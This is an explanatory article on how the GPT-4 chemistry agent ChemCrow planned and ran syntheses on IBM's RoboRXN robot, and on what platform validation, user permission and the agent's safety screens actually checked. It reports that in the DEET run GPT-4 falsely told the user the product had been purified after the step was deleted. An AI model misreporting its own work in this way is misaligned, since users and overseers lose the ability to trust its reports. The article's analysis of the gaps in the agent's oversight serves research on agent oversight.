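# Human permission and platform validation in ChemCrow's syntheses on IBM's RoboRXN robot

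## ChemCrow, RoboRXN and the four syntheses

ChemCrow is a chemistry agent in which a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, handles requests using chemistry software and other tools. In an October 2023 preprint, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) reported that ChemCrow had planned four syntheses and carried them out on RoboRXN, an IBM Research laboratory robot that takes instructions over the internet. The robot made the insect repellent DEET and three catalysts. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) published a revised version of the paper under the same title in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2024.

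Both versions describe the agent as running the syntheses autonomously. Both also mention an automatic check on IBM's side, which could reject a procedure, and a request for the user's permission just before the robot started. The two texts give uneven detail about how far software controlled these runs and how far people did.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text, and it can make mistakes on tasks that ordinary software does reliably. Bran and colleagues say, for example, that GPT-4 could not consistently multiply 12,345 by 98,765 or turn a systematic chemical name into a molecular structure. An agent passes such tasks to programs built for them. ChemCrow's instructions to GPT-4 list the tools, describe what each one does and what input it takes, and require the model to write in a fixed format with four keywords: Thought, Action, Action Input and Observation.

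In one task that the preprint shows in this format, the user asks for the product of a reaction that starts from 1-chloro-4-ethynylbenzene. Under Thought, GPT-4 writes that it needs the molecule's SMILES string, which spells out the molecule as a line of letters and symbols. Under Action it names the tool that converts names to SMILES, and under Action Input it gives the molecule's name. Text generation then pauses while the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result, C#Cc1ccc(Cl)cc1, after the word Observation. GPT-4 then writes a new Thought, that it can now predict the reaction, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer. The design comes from two earlier systems, ReAct and MRKL, and an open framework called LangChain connects the model to the tools.

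Bran and colleagues put the number of tools at 18, though their methods section describes 19 under separate headings. Some search the web or the scientific literature, one runs Python code, and one puts a question to the user and waits for the reply. Others look up prices, patents, molecular weights or hazards. Two matter most here:

- ReactionPlanner requests a synthetic route and a predicted laboratory procedure for a target molecule.
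- ReactionExecute obtains such a plan, corrects it until IBM's platform accepts it, asks the user for permission and starts the robot.

ReactionExecute therefore runs several stages within a single Action of the main loop. Once the robot has started, GPT-4 receives a success message as its Observation.

The experiments used GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each next word, and a value this low should make repeated runs similar, though they still varied. Bran and colleagues ran one reaction-prediction task five times. The tools led to the correct products every time, but in two runs GPT-4 misread one product's SMILES string and then explained the chemistry incorrectly. A successful run is therefore weak evidence that the next one would succeed.

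According to the journal article, someone with access to the same tools could have used them one by one and would probably have got the same result. ChemCrow automates the choosing and chaining of tools, and IBM supplies the predictions about how to make a molecule.

### RXN for Chemistry and RoboRXN

RXN for Chemistry is IBM's online service for predicting reactions. IBM launched it free of charge in August 2018, according to IBM Research's 2020 account, *RoboRXN*. The service's models translate the SMILES strings of the starting materials into the string of the product, as if translating a sentence from one language to another. In October 2019, after work with chemists at the University of Pisa, IBM added retrosynthesis, which works backward from a target molecule to materials from which a chemist could make it. Another model predicts the laboratory procedure as an action sequence, an ordered,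 machine-readable list of steps such as adding a reagent, stirring or concentrating a solution.

Vaucher, Manica and colleagues (2023), members of the IBM team, reported in their talk *Increasing the adoption of machine learning technologies by chemists* that the service had about 35,000 registered users by early 2023. People could use it through a web browser, and programs could use it, as ChemCrow did, through an interface called RXN4Chemistry.

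RoboRXN connects this software to a machine that handles chemicals. IEEE Spectrum's *Robotics, AI, and Cloud Computing Combine to Supercharge Chemical and Drug Synthesis* recounts that IBM showed it to about twenty journalists in a remote demonstration in August 2020 and let one of them choose the molecule. The molecule was 3-bromobenzylamine, a candidate COVID-19 drug. Chemistry World reported that the robot made it within an hour and analysed the solution itself. *IBM announces AI based chemistry lab* (2020) mentions a limit of five synthetic steps at that time. ChemCrow's four procedures would have fit within that limit, since each contains one reaction.

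Remote users began by connecting through a browser and drawing or pasting in a molecule, according to IBM's instructions as relayed by Robotics and Automation News (2020). The platform then proposed a way to make the molecule, and the researcher sent the instructions to the robot, according to Freethink's *Robots are running COVID-19 drug development*. Chemists could change the proposal before sending it. "You are free to change what's recommended," Teodoro Laino, who led the work at IBM, told Chemistry World.

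The exact machine used for the ChemCrow runs is harder to identify. IBM Research writes of programming "commercial automation hardware", and Laino told Freethink that the project was "hardware agnostic", meaning that different makes of equipment could be attached. *IBM Expands AI-Driven Materials Discovery Capabilities, Signs New Industry Collaborations* (2022), from the equipment maker Chemspeed, describes RoboRXN in combination with the company's automated synthesis systems. Bran and colleagues mention a 100 ml stainless-steel reactor in their experimental procedures but name no manufacturer or model, so a Chemspeed machine is only a reasonable guess.

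People have to stock and set up a robot of this kind before it can run unattended. Freethink reports that nobody assisted the robot in the laboratory during the 2020 demonstration, but that researchers have to build such a laboratory and supply it with chemicals beforehand. Wendy Warr, a consultant in chemical computing whom Chemistry World asked for an outside view, expected that preparing materials and setting up the robots would involve a lot of manual work.

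In principle, a program could also start the robot. The instructions for IBM's Python package show how to create a synthesis from a predicted route, fetch its list of actions and start it "on the robot (or simulator)", so the same command could also run only a simulation. It is unclear how many people could use this command on the real robot. In March 2023, Vaucher and colleagues still listed controlling the robot through the programming interface under "Outlook", on a slide with no further explanation.

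Bran and colleagues thank the RXN for Chemistry team for granting them limited access to the platform solely to carry out the syntheses they report. Two of the six authors, Oliver Schilter and Carlo Baldassari, gave IBM Research Europe as an affiliation, and Chemspeed lists a third, Philippe Schwaller, among the IBM team that won a 2022 prize for RXN for Chemistry. So although the runs were technically remote, the group included people with inside knowledge of the platform. The affiliations alone don't show what any of them did during the runs.

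It is unclear whether both services still operate in 2026. There are fairly good signs that RXN for Chemistry does. In June 2025, its *Quick start* gave new users instructions for opening an account at an address outside IBM's domain, and its credits page was still online in May 2026. In July 2026, the code of ToolUniverse, a Harvard laboratory's collection of scientific tools for AI agents, pointed to the same address and included instructions to register there for a free key. But documentation can stay online after a service closes, and the code contains no record of a recent successful request.

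There is less evidence about the robot. The ToolUniverse code covers reaction prediction and retrosynthesis but has no command for launching a synthesis. As of November 2025, RXN for Chemistry's *Tools available via Python API Wrapper* covers the steps only up to editing a list of actions. This is equally consistent with outside users having lost access to the robot and with most of them never having had it.

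### The four products

The four products are DEET, which Bran and colleagues sometimes call "an insect repellent", and three catalysts. The catalysts are thioureas, molecules built around a carbon atom bonded to one sulphur and two nitrogen atoms. They are also organocatalysts, meaning they speed up a reaction without containing a metal. The thiourea part speeds up the reaction by forming hydrogen bonds to one of the reacting molecules. Each catalyst is named after a chemist whose group published work on it in the early 2000s.

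| Product | Chemical name | Use |
|---|---|---|
| DEET | N,N-diethyl-m-toluamide | Repels insects |
| Schreiner's catalyst | 1,3-bis[3,5-bis(trifluoromethyl)phenyl]thiourea | Speeds up Diels–Alder reactions, which join two molecules into a six-membered ring |
| Takemoto's catalyst | 1-[3,5-bis(trifluoromethyl)phenyl]-3-[(1R,2R)-2-(dimethylamino)cyclohexyl]thiourea | Promotes Michael reactions, here the addition of malonates to nitroolefins |
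| Ricci's catalyst | 1-[3,5-bis(trifluoromethyl)phenyl]-3-[(1R,2S)-2-hydroxyindan-1-yl]thiourea | Promotes Friedel–Crafts alkylation, here the attachment of nitroalkenes to indoles |

Takemoto's and Ricci's catalysts also steer a reaction towards one of the two mirror-image forms that many molecules have. Chemists call this enantioselective catalysis.

None of the four compounds was new. DEET is so well known that when chemists compared answers on how to make it, GPT-4 without any tools did better than ChemCrow, which Bran and colleagues attribute to memorised training data. The syntheses therefore test whether an agent can turn a request for a known molecule into a physical synthesis, and provide little evidence about whether it can invent chemistry. ChemCrow also proposed a fifth compound, a new light-absorbing molecule, but its published procedure uses round-bottom flasks, and Bran and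 colleagues do not count it among the RoboRXN syntheses.

### From prompt to sample

Bran and colleagues quote two user prompts as examples. One is "Plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent". The other begins "Find a thiourea organocatalyst which accelerates the Diels-Alder reaction" and continues, in a separate sentence, "After you find it, please plan and execute a synthesis for this organocatalyst". (The preprint has a shorter wording of this request.) Neither prompt contains a recipe, a quantity or even the name of a molecule. Between such a sentence and a measured sample lie these stages:

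1. The user types the request.
2. ChemCrow searches for a suitable molecule and converts its name to a SMILES string.
3. Safety tools compare the molecule with lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and look up whether it is explosive.
4. RXN for Chemistry predicts a route and an action sequence.
5. IBM's platform checks whether the robot can carry out the sequence, and a language model edits it until the platform accepts it.
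6. ReactionExecute asks the user for permission to start.
7. The robot runs the reaction.
8. A sample of the mixture goes into an instrument that separates its components and measures their masses.

The question is which of these stages software checked, which a person checked, and which the documents don't describe. Bran and colleagues write that human operators and expert chemists exercise "a heavy level of review and control" wherever chemistry is automated. This statement is about platforms in general and doesn't specify who looked at these four procedures or when.

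Platform validation is the automatic check in stage 5. A "valid" sequence has passed that check but may still be unsafe or chemically wrong. Launch permission is the user's yes or no in stage 6. Review means that a person reads the procedure to check that it is safe and makes chemical sense, and a user can give permission without doing this. The user, who types the prompt, may not be the operator, who runs the robot on site.

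## How a target molecule became a list of robot actions

Each entry in an action sequence has a type, such as Add or Stir, and properties, such as which substance to add or how long to stir. ChemCrow's ReactionPlanner tool obtained such a sequence using only the target molecule's SMILES string as input.

### From the target to a procedure

The log of the DEET run shows the order of events. It is one of the run logs in ur-whitelab's *ChemCrow-runs*, a public collection from Andrew White's laboratory at the University of Rochester, where ReactionPlanner has the name RXNPlanner. By the time GPT-4 called the tool, it had found DEET through a web search and looked up its SMILES string. Then:

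1. ReactionPlanner sent the string to RXN for Chemistry and requested a retrosynthesis.
2. The service returned 16 possible routes.
3. The tool selected one. The log gives no reason for the choice.
4. The tool requested a procedure for that route, which had a single reaction, and IBM's action-prediction model supplied the action sequence.
5. A language model rewrote the sequence as numbered instructions in English, which GPT-4 received as its Observation.

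Bran and colleagues added the rewriting step themselves, to connect IBM's machine-readable output to ChemCrow. For DEET, the resulting text tells the reader to add 0.5 mmol of 3-methylbenzoyl chloride, add 0.3 ml of diethylamine dropwise, stir for 24 hours at 25 °C, concentrate the mixture, purify the product and store it. (A millimole, or mmol, is a fixed number of molecules, so its weight depends on the substance.)

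The robot worked from a separately fetched procedure, not from this text. When GPT-4 called ReactionExecute, it passed only the SMILES string, and ReactionExecute selected a route again and fetched a procedure with a different identifier. Both identifiers look like those of the database MongoDB, which begin with the time of creation. If they are, they were created 140 seconds apart on 19 May 2023. The two procedures were probably much the same, since both included a purification step and the robot's status display lists the other actions in the same order as the English text. But the log contains no comparison of the two, so a person who had read the English plan could not be sure that the robot would receive the same procedure.

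### The vocabulary of actions

Chemists usually publish procedures as prose. *Chemputation and the Standardization of Chemical Informatics* notes that such prose can be hard for machines to interpret, and that the accompanying reaction diagrams omit much of the necessary knowledge. The IBM team of Vaucher, Zipoli and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *Automated extraction of chemical synthesis actions from experimental procedures* by defining a fixed set of actions and training a model to translate English procedures into them. The model's output matched the reference exactly for 60.8% of the test sentences.

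The types cover common laboratory operations. Concentrate means evaporating solvent, Extract and Wash move substances between liquids that don't mix, and Yield marks the product. This vocabulary and a large collection of patents let the team train a second model to predict procedures for reactions it had not seen. *Inferring experimental procedures from text-based representations of chemical reactions* (Vaucher, Schwaller and colleagues, 2021) presented that model, Smiles2Actions, and Bran and colleagues cite the paper for the action-prediction step in ReactionPlanner. In the blog post *Predicting experimental steps for arbitrary chemical equations*, a member of the IBM team called the model "in essence the brain of IBM RoboRXN".

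Before training, the team simplified the sequences by replacing the names of molecules with their positions in the reaction, and exact temperatures and durations with broad ranges. Software can convert each range the model predicts back into a standard value. The blog post includes a patent procedure in which sodium borohydride reacts with an ester, and the table follows the procedure's first five actions. The last column applies the standard values from the 2021 paper to show what a robot would receive if the model reproduced the sequence perfectly.

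| Extracted from the patent | Form used in training | With standard values filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Add the ester (0.7 g, 2.65 mmol) | Add molecule 2 | Add the ester |
| Add ethanol | Add molecule 1 | Add ethanol |
| Set temperature to 10–15 °C | Set temperature to range 4 | Set temperature to 25 °C |
| Add sodium borohydride (0.25 g, 6.6 mmol) over 20 min | Add molecule 3 over duration 1 | Add sodium borohydride over 10 min |
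| Stir for 3.5 h at 20–25 °C | Stir for duration 3 at range 4 | Stir for 8 h at 25 °C |

The actions no longer include the amounts or the cooling. Range 4 runs from 10 to 40 °C, so a mixture that the patent's chemists chilled before adding a reactive substance ends up at room temperature. Vaucher and colleagues defend the ranges by arguing that most reactions tolerate some variation and that patents often report conditions loosely, with words such as "overnight". That is reasonable for many reactions, but less reassuring where chemists cool a mixture to control the heat that a reaction gives off.

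The ranges probably also explain the round numbers in ChemCrow's plans. The 24 hours at 25 °C for DEET are standard values for their ranges, and so is the one hour of stirring in some other plans. The model may have chosen only a range in each case, not the exact value.

### How good were the predicted procedures?

Vaucher and colleagues began with 8,377,878 reaction records from Pistachio, a database of reactions published in patents. Removing duplicates and records without a written procedure left 3,464,664. They then discarded four fifths of these, most often because they could not match the molecules in the procedure to those in the reaction, or because the text only referred to another procedure. Of the remaining 693,517 reactions, they used 554,813 for training and held back 69,352 for the final test.

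Smiles2Actions is a small, four-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Like IBM's reaction-prediction models, it works by translation, turning the SMILES strings of the starting materials and product into actions. The input must also include solvents and other helper substances, which IBM's retrosynthesis model was meant to supply. A solvent missing from the predicted route could therefore easily be missing from the procedure too, which may be why the DEET plan has no solvent.

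On the test reactions, 3.6% of the transformer's predictions matched the patent's sequence exactly. A simpler method, which copied the procedure of the most similar reaction in the training data, matched 6.65%. The transformer did better on a looser measure, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. By that measure, 68.7% of its predictions were at least 50% similar to the patent's sequence, compared with 55.5% for the copying method and 30% for sequences picked at random from reactions with the same number of molecules. Vaucher and colleagues preferred the transformer because it could adapt to features of a new reaction instead of relying on one similar reaction.

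Exact matches are rare partly because every action has to match. If each action matches the patent with probability p, independently of the others, a list of n actions matches entirely with probability pⁿ. Vaucher and colleagues averaged pⁿ over the lengths of the test sequences, set the average equal to 3.6% and obtained p = 72.7%. At that rate, a five-action list would match its patent about one time in five. The team acknowledges that actions aren't independent. A prediction can also differ from the patent and still work.

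A trained organic chemist therefore also judged 500 reactions. For each, the chemist saw the patent's sequence of actions and the predicted one in random order, without knowing which was which, and decided whether each was adequate.

| | Patent's sequence adequate | Patent's sequence inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted sequence adequate** | 191 | 122 |
| **Predicted sequence inadequate** | 108 | 79 |

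The chemist accepted 313 of the 500 predictions, or 62.6%, and 299 of the patents' own sequences. The difference of 14 could easily be due to chance. The model had roughly matched the quality of its training data, but the chemist had rejected two fifths of the patent sequences. Some of the errors came from the patents and some from the software that had extracted the actions.

The paper's abstract describes the accepted predictions as "adequate for execution without human intervention", which is more than the test showed. One chemist read the sequences, and nobody ran them. The sequences had no amounts, because the team had removed these from the data, and the chemist did not have to consider what a particular robot could do. A chemist might accept a step such as Purify because a chemist can choose a method, but a machine with no instruction for that step could not carry it out. The 62.6%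 figure is therefore best taken as one chemist's approval rate for outlines of procedures, and the share that RoboRXN could have run as written may have been much lower.

The 62.6% pass rate is also weak evidence about ChemCrow's four syntheses. They were short preparations of known compounds, probably easier than the average patent reaction, and IBM could have retrained the model by 2023. If the rate did apply to each of them, all four would pass the chemist's inspection about 15% of the time.

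The evaluation came from the model's developers, who had a commercial interest that their paper did not at first disclose. In November 2024, Vaucher, Schwaller and colleagues (2024) published an *Author Correction* that replaced their statement that they had no competing interests with one naming them as inventors on a patent filed by IBM. This is no reason to doubt the counts, which include 187 rejected predictions. In the 2021 paper, the developers also wrote that the model's predictions "should always be verified for safety prior to the actual synthesis", though they expected procedures that need no human intervention to arrive soon.

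Later projects have kept parts of this approach. *Deep learning-based automatic action extraction from structured chemical synthesis procedures* also turns patent text into actions, such as Add, MakeSolution and Yield, and uses them to identify the reactants and products. Zhang, Guy and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 for the conversion. One prompt turned a procedure from the literature into step-by-step instructions, and another turned those into a script for an automated reactor made by Mettler Toledo. Their system avoided a major source of error because it didn't have to predict the procedure, as Smiles2Actions did, but it needed one that had already been published.

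### Where the amounts came from

Smiles2Actions was trained on sequences without amounts, so the quantities in ChemCrow's plans must come from a later stage, which Bran and colleagues don't identify. The DEET plan gives a product mass of 500 mg, so IBM's software may have calculated the ingredient amounts from a default target mass. The language model that wrote the English version could also have changed or invented figures.

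Whatever the source, the figures don't add up. Each molecule of DEET requires one molecule of 3-methylbenzoyl chloride, so 0.5 mmol of the latter can produce at most 96 mg of DEET, about a fifth of the stated 500 mg. (The procedure that Bran and colleagues later reported for the robot used 3.2 mmol, along with 15 ml of the solvent dichloromethane.)

The first version of the preprint, from April 2023, has similar plans. One, for paracetamol, also has a target of 500 mg but starts with 0.5 mmol of 4-aminophenol, enough for 76 mg at most. Another, for a molecule related to paracetamol, lists 20 ml of the starting material, 0.2 ml of ethanol and 0.1 mmol of hydrogen gas. The amounts of starting material and solvent look reversed, and that much hydrogen could produce only about 21 mg of the 500 mg target. Vaucher and colleagues had warned of incomplete action sequences for reactions under hydrogen,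 because they had removed information about the surrounding gas from the training data.

Both plans also give the product's density as 997.77, which is the density of water in kilograms per cubic metre at about 22 °C. Two different molecules are unlikely to share a density to five figures, so this was presumably a default value.

None of this is obvious from reading the plans, which have numbered steps, familiar chemicals and plausible units. Bran and colleagues had a separate instance of GPT-4 grade ChemCrow's answers. It gave the paracetamol answer 8 out of 10, praising its "detailed steps", and gave the answer with 20 ml of starting material 9. It mentioned neither problem with the amounts. Bran and colleagues concluded from their wider evaluation that GPT-4 was an unreliable judge of chemical facts, so these grades are weak evidence of whether a chemist would have noticed the problems.

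### The atorvastatin plan and its lost warning

The April preprint also includes a log in which ChemCrow planned a synthesis of atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, though nobody ran the plan. At that stage, ChemCrow had the planner, then called the "Molecular synthesis planner", but the preprint describes no tool for starting a robot.

The planner's reply calls for 0.7 mmol of an ester and 0.1 ml of dichloromethane, followed by an hour of stirring, removal of the solvent and purification of the product. A chemist would recognise these as the usual steps of a procedure. One problem for a robot is that 0.1 ml of solvent is only a few drops, and Bran and colleagues list "not enough solvent" among the typical reasons why RoboRXN could not run a predicted procedure.

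The other problem is purification. The planner's reply includes a note that Purify "cannot currently be converted to a Chemspeed instruction". IBM's action vocabulary came from patents, where chemists purify products in many ways, and in the published examples Purify appears without a method. The robot needed instructions in its own format, and the software had none for Purify. The same note appears in the log of the DEET run, which went to RoboRXN. This makes it considerably more likely that the robot was a Chemspeed machine, although the note doesn't include a model name.

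GPT-4 read the planner's reply and wrote the final answer for the user. It kept the purification step but left out the note about the Chemspeed robot's limits. The omission was arguably sensible for a chemist working by hand, who could purify the product another way, but the note was the most useful sentence in the reply for anyone who meant to send the plan to the robot. GPT-4 might have been able to tell from the request which kind of user it had, but the planner's note had no label marking it as required in the final answer.

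In the DEET run, omitting the purification step led GPT-4 to give the user false information. ReactionPlanner's reply again included the note about Purify, and ReactionExecute deleted the step before launch so that the platform would accept the sequence. The robot's status display lists two additions, stirring, concentration and storage, but no purification. After receiving a message that the procedure was complete, GPT-4 wrote in its final answer that the mixture had been "concentrated, and purified to obtain DEET".

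## What the automatic checks tested and how rejected plans were repaired

Platform validation returns errors and warnings when it finds something in an action sequence that the robot can't carry out. For DEET, this check led ReactionExecute to delete the purification step. Bran and colleagues write that a person normally has to correct a rejected sequence before the robot can run it, and that ChemCrow removed the need for a person to do this.

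### The repair loop

ReactionExecute works through this cycle:

1. It requests a plan for the target molecule and obtains the action sequence.
2. It fetches the platform's validation results, which consist of errors and warnings.
3. A language model receives the results and edits the sequence, for example by increasing the amount of solvent.
4. The platform checks the edited sequence.
5. If problems remain, the language model edits the sequence again. Once the sequence is valid, ReactionExecute asks the user for permission to start.

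In the October 2023 preprint, Bran and colleagues call this function ActionCleaner. The 2024 article describes the same loop without the name.

An ordinary program could make the same corrections if its programmers wrote a rule for every possible error. A language model can respond to errors that no rule covers and choose among several edits, but nobody can be sure beforehand what it will change.

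Bran and colleagues don't name the model that made the edits (probably GPT-4), print its instructions, report how many rounds of repair each synthesis needed or mention a limit on the number of rounds. It is also slightly unclear whether a plan with warnings could pass. The description of ReactionExecute mentions repairing both errors and warnings, and the phrase "fully valid" suggests that both had to disappear. But the tool could have ignored warnings, since in most software they don't block an operation.

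### Why the two reported faults stop a robot

Bran and colleagues give two typical faults, "not enough solvent" and "invalid purify action". ChemCrow's plan for Takemoto's catalyst probably had both. The supplement to their article lists its six steps: add 0.3 mmol of one starting material, add 0.2 ml of the solvent tetrahydrofuran, add 0.5 mmol of the other starting material, stir for 24 hours at 25 °C, concentrate, and purify. Chemists on the evaluation panel rated this plan highly.

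The robot's reactor holds 100 ml, so 0.2 ml of solvent would fill one five-hundredth of it. Bran and colleagues don't explain the solvent error, but the likely reasons are physical. A stirrer can't mix a thin film at the bottom of a vessel, solids may not dissolve in so little liquid, and some of the liquid would stay on the walls and in the tubing. The final analysis would also have been impossible, because the robot's procedure for this catalyst takes a 0.3 ml sample, which is more than all the solvent in the plan. A chemist working by hand could avoid these problems by using a very small flask.

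Adding solvent fixes the mechanical problem but also changes the chemistry. When two dissolved substances A and B react in a single step, the rate in each millilitre is usually

rate = k[A][B],

where the square brackets stand for concentrations and k is a constant. Suppose that a repair raises the volume from 0.2 ml to 15 ml, roughly what the robot used, and leaves the amounts of A and B alone. Each concentration falls 75-fold, and the rate per millilitre falls by 75 × 75, or 5,625. There are 75 times as many millilitres, so the mixture as a whole initially forms product 75 times more slowly. A reaction that would have needed ten minutes now needs about twelve and a half hours. The catalyst did form, so dilution evidently didn't ruin this synthesis, but a slower reaction given the same stirring time would have been just as valid and might have produced almost nothing.

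The robot had no instruction for "Purify", and even naming a technique would leave many choices open. When Bran and colleagues purified their new light-absorbing molecule by hand, for example, they passed the mixture through a column of silica and changed the proportions of two solvents along the way. After a column like this, someone has to decide which portions of the liquid contain the product. A Purify action alone includes none of these details. *Tools available via Python API Wrapper*, the guide from RXN for Chemistry, tells users to remove the action because common robotic hardware doesn't support it.

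Deleting the purification step, as ReactionExecute did for DEET, lets the robot run the plan but leaves the product unpurified. The platform's checks would not detect the omission, since they cover only the steps that remain in the sequence. A crude sample may be enough to show that a reaction worked, but someone who wanted to use the catalyst would still have to purify it.

### What the Python package documents

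The reference pages for IBM's Python package (IBM RXN for Chemistry's *rxn4chemistry package*) and the later guide describe the calls a program must make to handle a synthesis.

| Purpose | Call | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Create | `create_synthesis_from_sequence` | Turns one predicted route into a synthesis and returns an identifier |
| Read the whole plan | `get_synthesis_plan` | Returns the reactions as a tree and all their actions as one list |
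| Read one reaction | `get_node_actions`; in the later guide, `get_reaction_settings` | Returns the actions for one reaction in the tree |
| Update | `update_node_actions`; in the later guide, `update_reaction_settings` | Stores a new list of actions for that reaction |
| Start | `start_synthesis` | Starts the synthesis on a robot or a simulator |
| Follow | `get_synthesis_status` | Returns the status of the run |

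The start call works only if the user's account has an active key for a robot or simulator. IBM could therefore control who could start a robot, whatever program sent the request. This human decision about access did not require anyone to read a particular procedure.

The update call replaces the entire list of actions for a reaction, so to correct one volume, a program reads the list, changes the number and sends everything back. The example in the reference pages is an Add action for 10 ml of ethanol, with separate fields for temperature, duration, atmosphere and whether to add the liquid drop by drop. If a language model produces the new list, it also has to copy correctly everything that should stay the same. It could fix the solvent but leave out a stirring step, and the platform would detect the omission only if it broke one of the platform's rules.

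All this is documented for the package, but for ChemCrow, Bran and colleagues state only that ReactionExecute is based on the RXN4Chemistry interface. ReactionExecute very probably read and updated sequences with calls like these, but the exact calls and the risk of copying errors are inferences.

The validation step is harder to trace, because neither the reference pages nor the guide describes a call that validates a sequence. IBM's example for version 1.14.0 of the package has no check between reading the actions and starting the run. Validation may have happened inside the update or start call, or ChemCrow may have used a function that IBM didn't document publicly. The robot runs also may not have used the public service, since the package can connect to a different server, an option that RXN for Chemistry provides for organisations with their own installation.

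The contents of a validation error are also undocumented. The reference pages cover communication failures, such as sending too many requests in a minute, and for at least one call they specify an empty reply if something goes wrong, but they give no format for errors about chemistry or equipment. That format would belong in the description of what the update call returns, which instead mentions a PDF report, apparently because someone copied the text from another entry.

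The two quoted faults suggest that an error message at least described the problem briefly. To be useful, it would also have to identify the action at fault. Ideally it would include the minimum volume the robot needs, so that the language model could correct the sequence in one attempt. Without that figure, the model would have to resubmit the sequence with different volumes until one passed, which would explain why Bran and colleagues describe the process as iterative.

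The guide shows a manual repair of a plan for 4-bromoacetanilide, a simple relative of paracetamol. After printing the predicted actions, it deletes the twelfth, Purify, and changes the fourth so that the robot no longer adds acetyl chloride drop by drop. The reason given for the second edit is that the robot adds solids "in pins", apparently a type of small container.

Acetyl chloride, however, is a liquid at room temperature. The guide may name the wrong substance or leave out a reason for the edit. Chemists often add acetyl chloride slowly because it reacts vigorously with amines and gives off heat, and the guide doesn't discuss whether adding it all at once would be safe. The edit shows that changing a procedure to suit the equipment can remove a precaution, even when a person makes the change.

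### ChemCrow's own safety checks

ChemCrow has its own tools that check for dangerous molecules, and these checks don't depend on whether IBM's robot can carry out a procedure.

ControlledChemicalCheck compares a molecule with the lists of chemical weapons and precursors kept by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinates export controls. ChemCrow runs this check automatically when a user asks how to make a molecule or asks the robot to make it. If the molecule is on a list, ChemCrow stops immediately.

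In the October 2023 preprint, the tool takes a CAS number, which identifies a known substance. In the 2024 article, it also accepts a SMILES string, so it can examine a molecule that has no CAS number. If a molecule isn't on the lists, the 2024 version also calculates how similar it is to each listed molecule and gives a warning if the highest score exceeds 0.35.

The score is the Tanimoto similarity. Software first breaks each molecule down into small structural features, each consisting of an atom and its immediate neighbours. If one molecule has a features, the other has b, and they share c, the similarity is

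T = c / (a + b − c).

The result is 0 for molecules that share no features and 1 for molecules with identical feature sets. Two molecules with 20 and 16 features that share 9 of them score 9/27, or 0.33, which triggers no warning. If they share 10, they score 10/26, or 0.38, and the warning appears.

A threshold of 0.35 is fairly low. Bran and colleagues report similarity scores of 0.385, 0.380 and 0.373 between the new light-absorbing molecule and the three most similar molecules in their training data. If the supplement used the same kind of features, all three pairs would exceed the threshold, even though the new molecule was different enough to count as a discovery. The test will therefore probably produce many false alarms, especially since similar structures don't always have similar effects. It can also miss molecules that have similar effects but different structures. These errors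 may be why a high score leads only to a warning.

The four robot syntheses probably took place before this test existed, since the October 2023 preprint already reports all four and doesn't mention a similarity warning.

ExplosiveCheck looks up a molecule in PubChem, a public database of chemicals, to see whether the international hazard-labelling system classes it as explosive. ChemCrow runs this check automatically when a user asks how to make a molecule, and gives the user a warning or an error if the molecule is classed as explosive. In one evaluation task, which asked for a molecule similar to nitroglycerin, ChemCrow found that the molecule was explosive and stopped before planning a synthesis. Bran and colleagues don't explain what happens when PubChem has no rating for a molecule. A missing rating could mean that the molecule is stable or that nobody has tested it.

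A third tool, SafetySummary, collects information about handling, hazards, environmental risks and legal controls. GPT-4 may fill gaps in the data if it makes clear that it has done so. The user can read the summary, but Bran and colleagues don't describe any result from the tool that stops a run.

The 2024 article describes these safeguards as a mixture of "hard-coded and prompted guidelines". The program itself runs a hard-coded check, while a prompted guideline is an instruction to GPT-4, which usually follows it but may not. For the list of controlled chemicals, the words "automatically invoked" and "immediately stops" suggest a hard-coded check. The article doesn't specify which of the other safeguards are hard-coded and which are prompted.

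All three safety tools examine individual molecules. During a synthesis request, they appear to check only the target, since ReactionPlanner and ReactionExecute receive only the target's SMILES string. Bran and colleagues don't describe an automatic check of the starting materials, solvents or by-products. They write that execution stops if "the proposed reaction is deemed dangerous", but none of the safety tools takes a reaction as its input. GPT-4 or a person would have to judge what happens when the ingredients are mixed.

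For DEET, an insect repellent, the automatic checks would therefore have confirmed that the product is neither a listed chemical weapon nor an explosive, which was never much in doubt. The more realistic hazards of making it come from the acid chloride and the amine, which give off heat when they react in the reactor.

### Executable, safe and sound

An action sequence is executable if the robot can physically carry out every step. It is safe if carrying it out doesn't put people or equipment at unacceptable risk. It is chemically sound if the steps can be expected to make a reasonable amount of the intended product, with reasonable purity where the user needs it.

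Platform validation is evidence that a sequence is executable, but not proof, because a valid sequence could still fail if a bottle is empty. When Bran and colleagues chose their light-absorbing molecule, they kept only candidates they could make from substances available in the laboratory, so there must have been an inventory. They don't mention whether validation used it.

The reaction of baking soda with vinegar shows how a plan can have one of these properties without another. One molecule of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, reacts with one unit of sodium bicarbonate, or baking soda, to give sodium acetate, water and carbon dioxide. Suppose a user wants 820 mg of sodium acetate, which takes 10 mmol of each ingredient. Suppose also that the platform checks only volumes and whether it supports each type of action. The sequences in the table are invented, and all use 15 ml of water.

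| Invented sequence | Executable? | Safe? | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine 10 mmol of each in an open vessel and stir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combine 10 mmol of acid with 1 mmol of bicarbonate in an open vessel and stir | Yes | Yes | No: it makes at most 82 mg |
| Combine 10 mmol of each in a sealed vessel that can't withstand pressure | Yes | No: the gas may burst the vessel | Yes |
| Combine 10 mmol of each in an open vessel, stir, and purify by an unspecified method | No | Yes | Yes |

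The sequence with too little bicarbonate has the wrong ratio of ingredients, but the platform accepts it because every volume is acceptable and the robot supports every action. The robot then accurately makes a tenth of the intended amount. A chemist would notice the mistake by comparing the two quantities.

The 10 mmol of carbon dioxide would take up roughly a quarter of a litre at normal pressure, but it would be trapped in the sealed vessel. The chemistry is correct, and each ingredient would pass a check for weapons or explosives. The danger comes from producing gas in a closed container. A platform could have a rule about this, but someone would have to think of it, and the software would need data showing that the reaction produces gas.

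The platform rejects the sequence that ends in purification, although a chemist might find nothing wrong with it. Whether the platform accepts or rejects a plan is therefore weak evidence of whether the plan is safe.

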